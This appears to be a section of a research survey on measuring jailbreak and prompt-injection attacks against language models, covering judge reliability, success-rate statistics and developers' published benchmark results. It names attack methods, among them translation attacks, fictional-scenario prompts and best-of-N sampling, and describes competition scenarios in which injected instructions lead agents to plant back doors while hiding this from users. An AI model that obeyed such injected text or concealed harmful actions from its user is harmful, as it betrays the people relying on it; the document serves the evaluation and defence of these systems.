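Every success rate depends on judges, which decide which outputs are harmful without a precise definition. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks, including one that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, on three open models. The translation attack's success rate was 96.0% according to a keyword check for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model with a rubric for useful answers. It ranked first of the eight attacks with the first two judges and last with the third. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

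### What is the judge asked?

Judges often disagree because they measure different things. A keyword check tests only whether the model refused, so it counts gibberish as a success and can miss real successes. When *Depth, Not Breadth* tested SAGE, 31% of the successful responses from Qwen2.5 7B opened with a refusal but then did the task.

Other judges label an output harmful if the model complied, meaning that it tried to do what the attacker wanted. By this standard, confidently written instructions that would never work still count as a successful attack. A stricter judge labels an answer harmful only if it would help someone cause harm, which requires it to be specific and correct.

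Guard classifiers, which developers train to screen conversations, often look for harmful content or intent anywhere in the exchange. Zhang and colleagues compared one of them, WildGuard, with GPT-5-mini, which they asked to judge whether each response completed the harmful task. The two judges agreed on 87.6% of 310,000 responses. WildGuard tended to flag responses that repeated the harmful request without fulfilling it. The choice of judge changed which model looked safer in the attack on SAGE with encoded requests. GPT-5-mini counted 22 broken goals for Qwen2.5 7B and 15 for Gemma 2 9B, while WildGuard counted 12 and 25.

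These judges differ in which kinds of attack they count as successful, not only in how strict they are. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the classifier that counted most of the translation attacks as successful counted none of the attempts with DeepInception, an attack that uses fictional scenarios. The usefulness rubric counted 37.3% of the DeepInception attempts as successful.

How a judge should assess an output depends on the type of harm. Instructions for a crime are dangerous only if they work, but a harassing message does harm as soon as someone sends it, so it makes little sense to judge the message by whether it is useful. Testers therefore need to write down what counts as success for each kind of goal, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that they seldom do. Without such a definition, nobody can measure a judge's accuracy, because there is no agreed right answer to compare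 its verdicts with.

### Empty jailbreaks

The complaint that many reported jailbreaks produce nothing useful goes back to *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024). An earlier paper had reported that simply translating requests into Scots Gaelic had a 43% success rate against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

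They proposed a score that combines the model's willingness to answer with the quality of the answer:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and convincingness, and each rating is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness gets (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. A refusal gets 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

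To test the score, five people rated 1,361 responses to 17 jailbreaks, and their ratings were also rescaled to 0–1. The table compares some of the automated judges with the human ratings. A positive average error means the judge overrated the jailbreaks. The last column shows how well the judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

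| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The keyword check tended to rank the least harmful jailbreaks first. Souly and colleagues suggest this happens because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to lower the quality of its answers. In both experiments they ran to isolate this effect, rewriting requests in the style of a jailbreak made the model less able to answer them.

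However, a convincing answer can be wrong. The StrongREJECT score measures whether a language model rates a response as useful, and only an expert or a practical test can establish whether it would work. The models in the study are also old, so its results are better evidence about judges than about current jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues graded the severity of each success in their attack on SAGE. GPT-5-mini reread every response it had already counted as successful and assigned it one of three levels. A level 0 response has the structure of an answer but no substance, a level 1 response is concrete in places, and a level 2 response gives specifics that someone could use. The table shows how many of 100 goals the attack succeeded on within 100 attempts, first counting any success and then counting only level 2 responses.

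| Model | Any success | Useful success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67 | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15 | 1 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, 53% of the 469 successful responses were at level 0 and 12% were at level 2. SAGE doesn't seem to be the reason so many were mild, because on the three models with enough data, the share of useful responses with SAGE was within 3.5 percentage points of the share with no defense. The attack presents each request as a programming task, and models often put very little in the template.

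24 is a better estimate of the practical danger than 67, but it depends on the grader just as 67 depends on the judge. Zhang and colleagues caution that another grader might find a different proportion useful.

### How often do judges agree with people?

The most pessimistic audit is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026). They attacked four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, on 100 HarmBench goals using five methods: repeated plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, PAIR and best-of-N. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges, including the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard-3.

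Many of the judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly labeled 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from the 27B Gemma model. Changing the score threshold for labeling an output harmful didn't help much. JailJudge, another of the four judges, scored a random harmful output above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

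Agreement between the judges did not guarantee correctness, since on several goals all four were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. When three of them misjudged an output, the fourth usually did too, so a vote would often have produced the wrong label.

These errors also affected the ranking of attacks. On Gemma 3 1B, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged outputs that people also considered harmful), best-of-N fell to last place. That drop may be exaggerated, because the correction multiplies a share of goals by a share of responses, which is right only if each goal has a single flagged response. Best-of-N can produce many flagged responses per goal, and the attack succeeds on a goal if even one of them is truly harmful.

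The near-chance accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because people labeled only outputs that one judge, the fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved them from reading many obvious refusals, but it also removed the cases that judges find easiest. Suppose a test has 900 obvious refusals and 100 doubtful responses. A judge that correctly labels every refusal but only 55 of the doubtful responses is 95.5% accurate overall and 55% accurate on the doubtful ones. The audit measured something like the second figure, which still matters because a low success rate depends largely on how the judge labels doubtful responses.

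The labels also measured compliance, not usefulness. The labelers were told to ignore whether the content was accurate, and partial compliance with heavy caveats counted as harmful. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from judges that apply a different definition. Even by this generous standard, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged outputs harmful, which is 22%. (The paper's text gives 78% for the harmful outputs and 22% for the 5,205 harmless ones, apparently by swapping the two.)

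A smaller audit gave a much better result for one of the same judges. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses from the HarmBench designers' validation of their classifier, each labeled by three people. Gao compared that classifier with three small open language models, each prompted to say whether the response complied. About 45% of the responses were harmful. The true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flagged, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses it flagged. The last two columns are calculated from Gao's published precision, recall and counts.

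| Judge | TPR | FPR | Success rate the judge would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 1% | 3% |

Depending on the judge, the same responses would have a success rate of anywhere from 3% to 53%. The classifier flagged too many responses as harmful, and the prompted models missed too many that were. Gao did not tune the prompt, so its wording may explain some of the misses. The prompted models are also too small to show much about how a leading model would perform as a judge.

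The HarmBench classifier was 90% accurate overall in Gao's audit. This does not contradict the audit by Schwinn and colleagues, who tested the classifier on doubtful outputs from newer models. Gao's responses came from the classifier's own validation set, which includes easy cases.

More recent evaluation setups can be fairly reliable. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, three automated evaluators working together agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 jailbreak attempts. But they missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity, so the same reported jailbreak rate would mean a higher true rate in biology than in cybersecurity. The human labelers, who were not subject experts, checked whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct.

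A judge's reliability depends on how the question is designed as well as which model answers it. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods that all ran on the same language model. Their agreement with human labels still differed substantially. StrongREJECT did well on both datasets. The paper also favors JADES, which splits a request into smaller criteria and scores each one, over methods that ask for a single overall verdict.

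### Equal accuracy, different scores

A judge's error rates determine how far a reported success rate is from the true one. Let α be the true share of harmful responses when the attacker tries each goal once. The judge flags a share TPR of the harmful responses, which contributes TPR × α to the reported rate. It also flags a share FPR of the harmless ones, which contributes FPR × (1 − α). The expected rate is therefore

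expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. Suppose each system gives 1,000 responses, of which 500 are harmful:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| FPR | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 450 | 380 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 150 | 80 |
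| Reported success rate | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The judge makes 200 mistakes on each of two systems, A and B. Most are false alarms on A and misses on B, so A looks 14 points more vulnerable. Readers couldn't notice this if a paper reported only the judge's accuracy.

A judge's error rate can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack. Some attacks add strings of nonsense to the request, which may make the model produce confused text that a judge wrongly flags.

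False positives matter most when a system is well defended. If 1% of responses are truly harmful and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, the measured success rate will be 5.9%, and most of the counted successes will be false positives. If a better defense cut the true rate to zero, the measured rate would still be 5%.

### Correcting a rate

If testers know a judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

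α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for System A and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for System B. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with the error rates estimated from outputs that people have labeled. The paper also gives a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates.

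The correction works only if the judge is better than guessing, meaning its TPR exceeds its FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, so the result is unstable when they are close. In Gao's data, the difference is 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier and about 0.17 for Qwen2.5-7B. A one-point chance error in the reported rate therefore becomes an error of 1.2 points in the corrected rate for the classifier and about 6 points for Qwen. For a judge as poor as those in the Schwinn audit, the two rates would be so close that the correction would be of little use.

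Error rates measured on one model may also not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing them assumes the judge behaves the same way on both models. That assumption fails for systems A and B. If testers used A's error rates to correct B's score, they would get (0.46 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 27%, which would make B look even safer than the uncorrected 46% did.

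If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate of harmful outputs from its labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on judges for AI agents that carry out transactions, reports such a case and concludes that a 0% rate from a judge with low recall puts no limit on the true rate. A judge that catches 6% of harmful responses, as Qwen2.5-3B did in Gao's test, has about a 30% chance of missing all of them if there are 20.

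Gao suggests correcting the reported rate as Schwinn and colleagues did, by multiplying it by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but does not add back the successes that the judge missed. The correction works for the HarmBench classifier, lowering the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%, but it only lowers the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 8% to just under 8%.

Precision also depends on how often attacks succeed, so it carries over to a new test even less well than TPR and FPR do. In Gao's sample, where 45% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5%. With the same error rates and only 5% of responses harmful, it would be 24%. This may partly explain why 78% of the outputs in the Schwinn audit were false alarms, even though the judge that selected them had agreed well with people in 2024. When an attack makes thousands of mostly unsuccessful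 attempts, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real successes.

For agents, testers can reduce the problem by using a program to check whatever it can. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of their assignment, uses a judge only for runs in which the program found no violation. If the program finds violations in 10% of runs, and the judge flags 20% of the rest, the combined rate is 10% + 90% × 20% = 28%. Because this judge flags too many runs, the paper also reports the program's rate alone as a lower limit. It calculates a corrected rate only to show how much the result depends on the judge's errors. If the judge's TPR and specificity (1 − FPR) were both 90%, for example, the corrected rate would be about 21%.

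### When any success counts

The formula above is for single attempts. When any success in N attempts counts, false alarms accumulate in the same way as real successes. For a goal that the attack never really achieves, and a judge whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − (1 − FPR)^N.

With an FPR of 0.5%, attacks on a completely secure system would appear to succeed on about 39 of 100 goals after 100 attempts at each. Keeping that figure to 1% would require a judge that wrongly flags only about one harmless response in 10,000, a far lower rate than in any of the audits above.

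As the number of attempts grows, a judge's misses matter less and its false alarms matter more. Suppose five of a goal's 100 responses are truly harmful, and the judge catches only 20% of harmful responses. The chance that it catches at least one of the five is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. A judge that works well for ASR@1 can therefore be a bad choice for ASR@100.

Zhang and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 9B with random character changes while SemanticSmooth, the defense that rewords requests, protected it. GPT-5-mini classified 1.9% of single attempts as successful, and WildGuard classified 18.2% as successful. Over 100 attempts, GPT-5-mini counted 41 broken goals and WildGuard counted 99. The gap between the judges grew from 16 points to 58, probably because the reworded requests reappeared in the responses and WildGuard flagged them.

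False alarms do little to inflate the count of broken goals when an attack really does break nearly all of them. On Qwen2.5 7B with no defense, switching from a weaker judge to GPT-5-mini lowered the measured success rate of single attempts from 67.3% to 51.8%, but both judges counted 98 of the 100 goals as broken. Accumulated false alarms are therefore most misleading for the systems with the best defenses, where few goals are really broken and a false alarm is more likely to add one to the count.

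Real errors are not fully independent. If a model refuses in the same words every time, a judge will usually give the same verdict every time, so the false alarms cluster on fewer goals than the formula predicts. Attacks that use a judge's scores to improve can also find outputs that the judge wrongly labels harmful. When Schwinn and colleagues compared early and late outputs from several attacks, human raters did not find the later ones clearly more harmful. This is limited evidence because the raters saw only outputs that had already passed the StrongREJECT filter.

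Combining techniques has the same effect as repeating one. If 34 techniques each get one attempt at each of 100 goals, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% has a 16% chance of wrongly counting any given goal as broken. Technique coverage is distorted more, because each technique has 100 chances to be wrongly counted as successful. Even if none of the 34 worked, the judge would on average count about 13 of them as successful.

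### Remedies

The most dependable remedy is for people to read the outputs a judge flags, as Hughes and colleagues did in the original Best-of-N study. This is manageable because flagged outputs are usually rare. In the SAGE attack on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5-mini flagged 469 of 10,000 responses. A reader could also stop at the first confirmed success for each goal.

Reading the flagged outputs doesn't reveal the successful attacks that the judge missed, so testers also have to read a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they read 300 of the 9,531 unflagged responses and find none harmful, up to 1% of the unflagged responses, or about 95, could still be harmful (at 95% confidence). Human readers also need a clear definition of success. Nguyen and colleagues had none for their informal reading of the Llama 2 answers and relied on one person's subjective judgment.

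Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per goal instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged output has a 22% chance of being truly harmful, independently of the others, a single one has a 78% chance of being a false alarm, but with twelve there is a 95% chance that at least one is harmful. Independence is doubtful, however, because if a goal was never broken, all of its flagged outputs are false alarms. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about ten of 1,000 harmless responses to such a goal, and the same calculation would wrongly give a 92% chance that the goal was broken. Extra flagged outputs help mainly by giving a human reader more candidates to check.

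Using several judges has a similar weakness. If two judges each had a false positive rate of 0.5% and their errors were independent, both would flag only one in 40,000 harmless responses. The judges in the Schwinn audit shared mistakes, which suggests the real benefit would be much smaller, at least for judges of that kind.

Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack. This would expose cases like Systems A and B and provide the numbers needed for the correction. However, to show that a false positive rate is below 0.5%, testers need about 600 harmless responses with no false alarms. For four models and five attacks, that comes to 12,000 labels, nearly twice as many as Schwinn and colleagues collected. Testers who can't collect that many could concentrate on the comparisons that their conclusions depend on.

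In practice, judges are often validated much less thoroughly. *Depth, Not Breadth* checked its judge, GPT-5-mini, against 100 responses that one of the researchers labeled. None of the 100 came from a best-of-N attack or from the four models in the study. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and base their claims on comparisons made with the same judge. That is sensible, but it doesn't help if the judge makes more mistakes with one attack or defense than with another.

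Severity thresholds remove many empty successes and should make the rest easier for people to check. They work best for goals such as weapons or hacking, where harm depends on specific information. Testers should publish the results at every level, because a partly useful response may reveal a weakness that a better attack could exploit.

Testers can also choose goals that are easier to judge. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues selected questions with factual answers that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so that labelers could verify the responses. Schwinn and colleagues kept the 41 of their 100 goals on which judges did best, which raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because they used the same labels to choose the goals and to measure accuracy. Choosing goals this way can also exclude harms that are hard to recognize,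 such as subtle propaganda, from the benchmark.

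## What do multi-attempt tests of released models show?

In November 2025, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. The card reports how often prompt injections succeeded after one, ten and 100 attempts. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test with its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. The attacks came from an online arena where thousands of people try to break models, and Gray Swan kept those that had worked on several models.

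Prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Some rival models had rates as high as 92%. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The prediction for ten attempts is close to the measured rate, but the one for 100 is far too high because scenarios differ in difficulty.

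### A public competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which 464 people attacked Opus 4.5 and 12 other models for $40,000 in prizes. Each of the 41 scenarios paired an ordinary task with a harmful action, such as adding a back door to a program. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

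The participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include every attempt, but participants submitted only 67,634 for a verdict, usually after several drafts. Of the submitted attempts, 12.8% succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-message attacks because attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. That is reasonable given how much the attackers knew, but the rates also average over beginners and experts. A small number of skilled people produced much of the success, so an expert could do considerably better than the average.

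The gap between models is smaller when measured by goal coverage than by success rate. In the main rounds, which used 37 of the scenarios, attackers achieved their goal in all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 13 on Opus 4.5. An attempt was 17 times as likely to succeed on Gemini, but attackers achieved fewer than three times as many goals on it. For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This count includes repeated successes on the same goal, so it doesn't show that more attempts would have achieved new goals.

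One attack template, with small changes of wording, worked on 21 of the 41 goals and on nine models. A single participant submitted all 63 successful attacks that used it. Counting successes would record 63 separate failures, although one fix might stop most of these attacks.

The researchers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So the result of a replay test depends heavily on which models the attacks were first written for.

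### The July 2026 benchmark

Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 drops ART because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result on it for several releases. The card instead uses Gray Swan's newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and several AI developers. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. The figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

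| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. One attempt on Sol was more likely to succeed than 15 attempts on Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. That difference in setup therefore does not explain Claude's lead. Anthropic warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro with the rest, because participants in the competition that supplied the attacks had targeted it directly.

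The two benchmarks use different scenarios and attacks, so their results don't form a single trend. ART also includes goals such as getting a model to write prohibited content, while IPI concentrates on irreversible actions such as deleting data or sending money. The drop from Opus 4.5's 33.6% at ten attempts to Opus 5's 2.0% at 15 therefore does not show a seventeenfold improvement in eight months. Even for Opus 4.5 alone, the success rate of single attacks varied with the test. It was 4.7% on ART, 0.5% in the public competition and 2.5% when researchers replayed the competition's successful attacks. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is better evidence of progress, since both models were tested on the same benchmark.

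The new figures also stop at 15 attempts, while ART went up to 100. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks for 28 scenarios, or about 40 per scenario, which is too few for 100 different attempts at each. The 2.0% figure doesn't show whether a more persistent attacker would succeed against Opus 5 in 5% or 30% of scenarios.

### The same model on different surfaces

An agent's surface is the kind of environment it works in, such as a code repository or a web browser. One model's results can differ greatly between surfaces. VentureBeat reports that no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding test, even with 200 attempts per scenario. When the model operated a computer through a graphical interface, however, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

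Models differ in where they are most vulnerable. In the public competition, attacks on agents that call software tools succeeded most often (4.8%), followed by attacks on computer use (3.1%) and coding (2.5%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.5 were both more vulnerable in computer use than in tool use.

The Opus 5 card lets readers compare four models on several surfaces. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, a Gray Swan attack program that learns from its results, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, the attacks came from professional red teamers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table shows how many scenarios the attackers broke at least once when the models used extended reasoning and had no additional safeguards.

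| Model | IPI, 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 13 of 40 | 1 of 14 | 11 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 8 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 71 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23 of 40 | 7 of 14 | 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 7 of 40 | 4 of 14 | 9 of 129 |

Sonnet 5 has the worst IPI score of the four models and the best results in coding and browsing. Mythos 5 is close to Opus 5 on IPI, but attackers broke 55% of its browser scenarios, compared with 9% for Opus 5. A developer who chose a model for a browser agent by its IPI score could easily choose one that is more vulnerable to browser attacks.

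Anthropic also reports the share of individual attempts that succeeded, which sometimes gives a different impression from the share of scenarios broken. In the computer-use test, 0.54% of attempts worked on Opus 5 and 0.82% on Mythos 5, or about 15 and 23 successes. All of Opus 5's successes were in one scenario, while Mythos 5's were spread over four. These tests are small, so one broken scenario out of 14 is consistent with a true share of breakable scenarios as high as 34%.

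Safeguards can lower the success rate of single attempts without protecting more scenarios. In the computer-use test, Anthropic's prompt-injection probes, which inspect outside material before the model acts on it, cut the success rate of attempts on Opus 4.8 from 7.1% to 5.1%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight. Similarly, in the 2025 card, safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut the single-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the rate at 200 attempts rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. Both increases are probably due to chance, since each amounts to about one scenario. But an attacker with 200 tries can evidently still succeed when each try is a third less likely to work. The probes helped more for Opus 5 in coding, where broken scenarios fell from 13 to four.

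The strongest result came from the browser test, where no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios with Anthropic's "auto mode" on. Auto mode combines the probes with a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder stresses that the result holds only with this mode on. Zero successes in 129 scenarios still leaves an upper limit of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that ten such attempts would break, and ten attempts is far fewer than the 200 in the other tests.

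Results from different cards are hard to compare even when the attack program has the same name. In coding tests with 200 attempts, Shade broke 10% of scenarios on Opus 4.5, none on Opus 4.6, 58% on Opus 4.8 and 33% on Opus 5. A change in the attacker explains the higher recent rates better than Claude becoming much easier to attack. For the Opus 5 card, Shade was first tuned on the same 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models, and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker on the newer ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of the earlier models, the attacker was tuned to it but not to Opus 5, which could exaggerate the progress between the two.

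### What each developer publishes

Few developers publish enough for such comparisons. A VentureBeat survey of safety documents from spring 2026 found these differences:

| Developer and model | Surfaces tested for prompt injection | Several attempt counts? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Yes |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors to outside services | No, a single score |
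| Google, Gemini 3 series | None published | No |
| Meta, Llama | AgentDojo tasks | No |

OpenAI published more results in August, though still as averages over attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by GPT-Red, OpenAI's own attacking model, succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material worked more often, at rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

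By these figures Luna is the most robust of the three and Sol the least, the reverse of their order on the IPI benchmark. Attacks can succeed less often per attempt on one model than on another and still break more goals, as in the SAGE tests, but repeated attempts alone don't explain Luna's IPI result of 43.9%. If each attempt on Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time on average, 15 independent attempts would break at most 36% of scenarios, and would reach 36% only if all scenarios were equally difficult. The IPI attacks must therefore have been more effective against Luna than OpenAI's were. A single average from a developer's test can thus misrank even the developer's own models for someone who faces other attacks.

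VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, an outside testing company, found that the jailbreak success rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% in conversations with several turns. VentureBeat attributes the increase to persistence, but a longer conversation is also a different technique, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of repeated attempts.

All of these models have successors. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and Anthropic released its latest flagship models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card for those two models again has a section on prompt injection in agents, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison of developers above describes their practice up to the summer of 2026, and its success rates do not apply to Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or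 Gemini 4.

### Jailbreaks of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives detailed jailbreak counts. The first version, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a revision added Fable 5.1. An open model without safety training wrote the attacks. Two kinds of attack ran on all three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. One rewords the request persuasively and tries it once. The other is the adaptive attack described earlier, a tree search that develops the most promising of several rewordings. An attack counts as successful only if at least four of five judge models classify the response as harmful.

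| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording | 235 (3.0%) | 33 (0.4%) | 597 (7.6%) |
| Tree search | 667 (8.5%) | 393 (5.0%) | 685 (8.8%) |
| Both, out of 15,652 attacks | 902 (5.8%) | 426 (2.7%) | 1,282 (8.2%) |

The percentages in the last row are shares of attacks, not of goals. Both attacks may have succeeded on some of the same requests, so goal coverage for Fable 5.1 is between 8.8% (if the tree search succeeded on every request that the rewording did) and 16.4% (if the two never succeeded on the same request). For Fable 5 it is between 5.0% and 5.4%. The counts matter as well as the rates, because a rate of 2.7% still means 426 harmful responses that a program obtained with no human expert involved.

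Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell in Fable 5.1. The largest change was in the simplest attack, where successes rose from 33 to 597. However, a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1, which may account for part of the increase. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but not its size. Anthropic's own test results are also consistent with a decline. Its September card reports that Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In longer conversations, it did about as well as Mythos 5.

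The newer version did improve on child-safety requests, where the tree search's successes fell from 76 to 41. The models also had different weak points. Attacks succeeded on 27% of phishing and ransomware requests to Opus 4.8 but on almost none to the Fable models. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 46%. An operator therefore can't assume that an assessment of one version applies to the next.

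Part of Fable 5's advantage comes from not answering. It returned some text in response to 56% of the attacks, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attacks that got an answer, the tree search succeeded at nearly the same rate on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%). Franco concludes that these two models differ mostly in how often they decline to engage. The original figures are still correct, because an empty response gives an attacker nothing. Not answering would hurt ordinary users if the model also ignores harmless requests, which the study did not measure. For persuasive rewording, the models still differ when only answered attacks are counted, with success rates of 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

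The judges also affected the counts. The first version took a majority vote of three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the responses it saw, so a response almost always needed only one of the other two to agree. Under that rule, the tree search had a success rate of 11.5% on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% under the stricter rule. Fable 5 was the most robust model no matter how many of the five judges had to agree. Opus 4.8 was the weakest if one or two votes were enough, and Fable 5.1 was the weakest if at least three were needed.

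### Who chooses the benchmark?

Franco's study came from an outside institute, but most figures in system cards come from tests that the developer chose to run and publish. The developer decides which surfaces to include, how many attempts to report and when to replace a benchmark. Anthropic had a good reason to replace a saturated benchmark, but the change made it harder to track robustness over time.

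Developers also help build the tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta worked on the scenarios for the public competition, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. There is some evidence against simple favoritism. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, and 51% of the replayed attacks succeeded against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, the second-worst result, even though Amazon helped design the scenarios.

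Participating companies gain a less visible advantage from the data, because the organizers gave each company the attacks on its own models and on the open models. Training on those attacks makes a company's models safer against similar ones, which is the purpose of sharing them. But the models may then score better on a later benchmark from the same organizers, even one with new scenarios, without improving as much against unfamiliar attacks.

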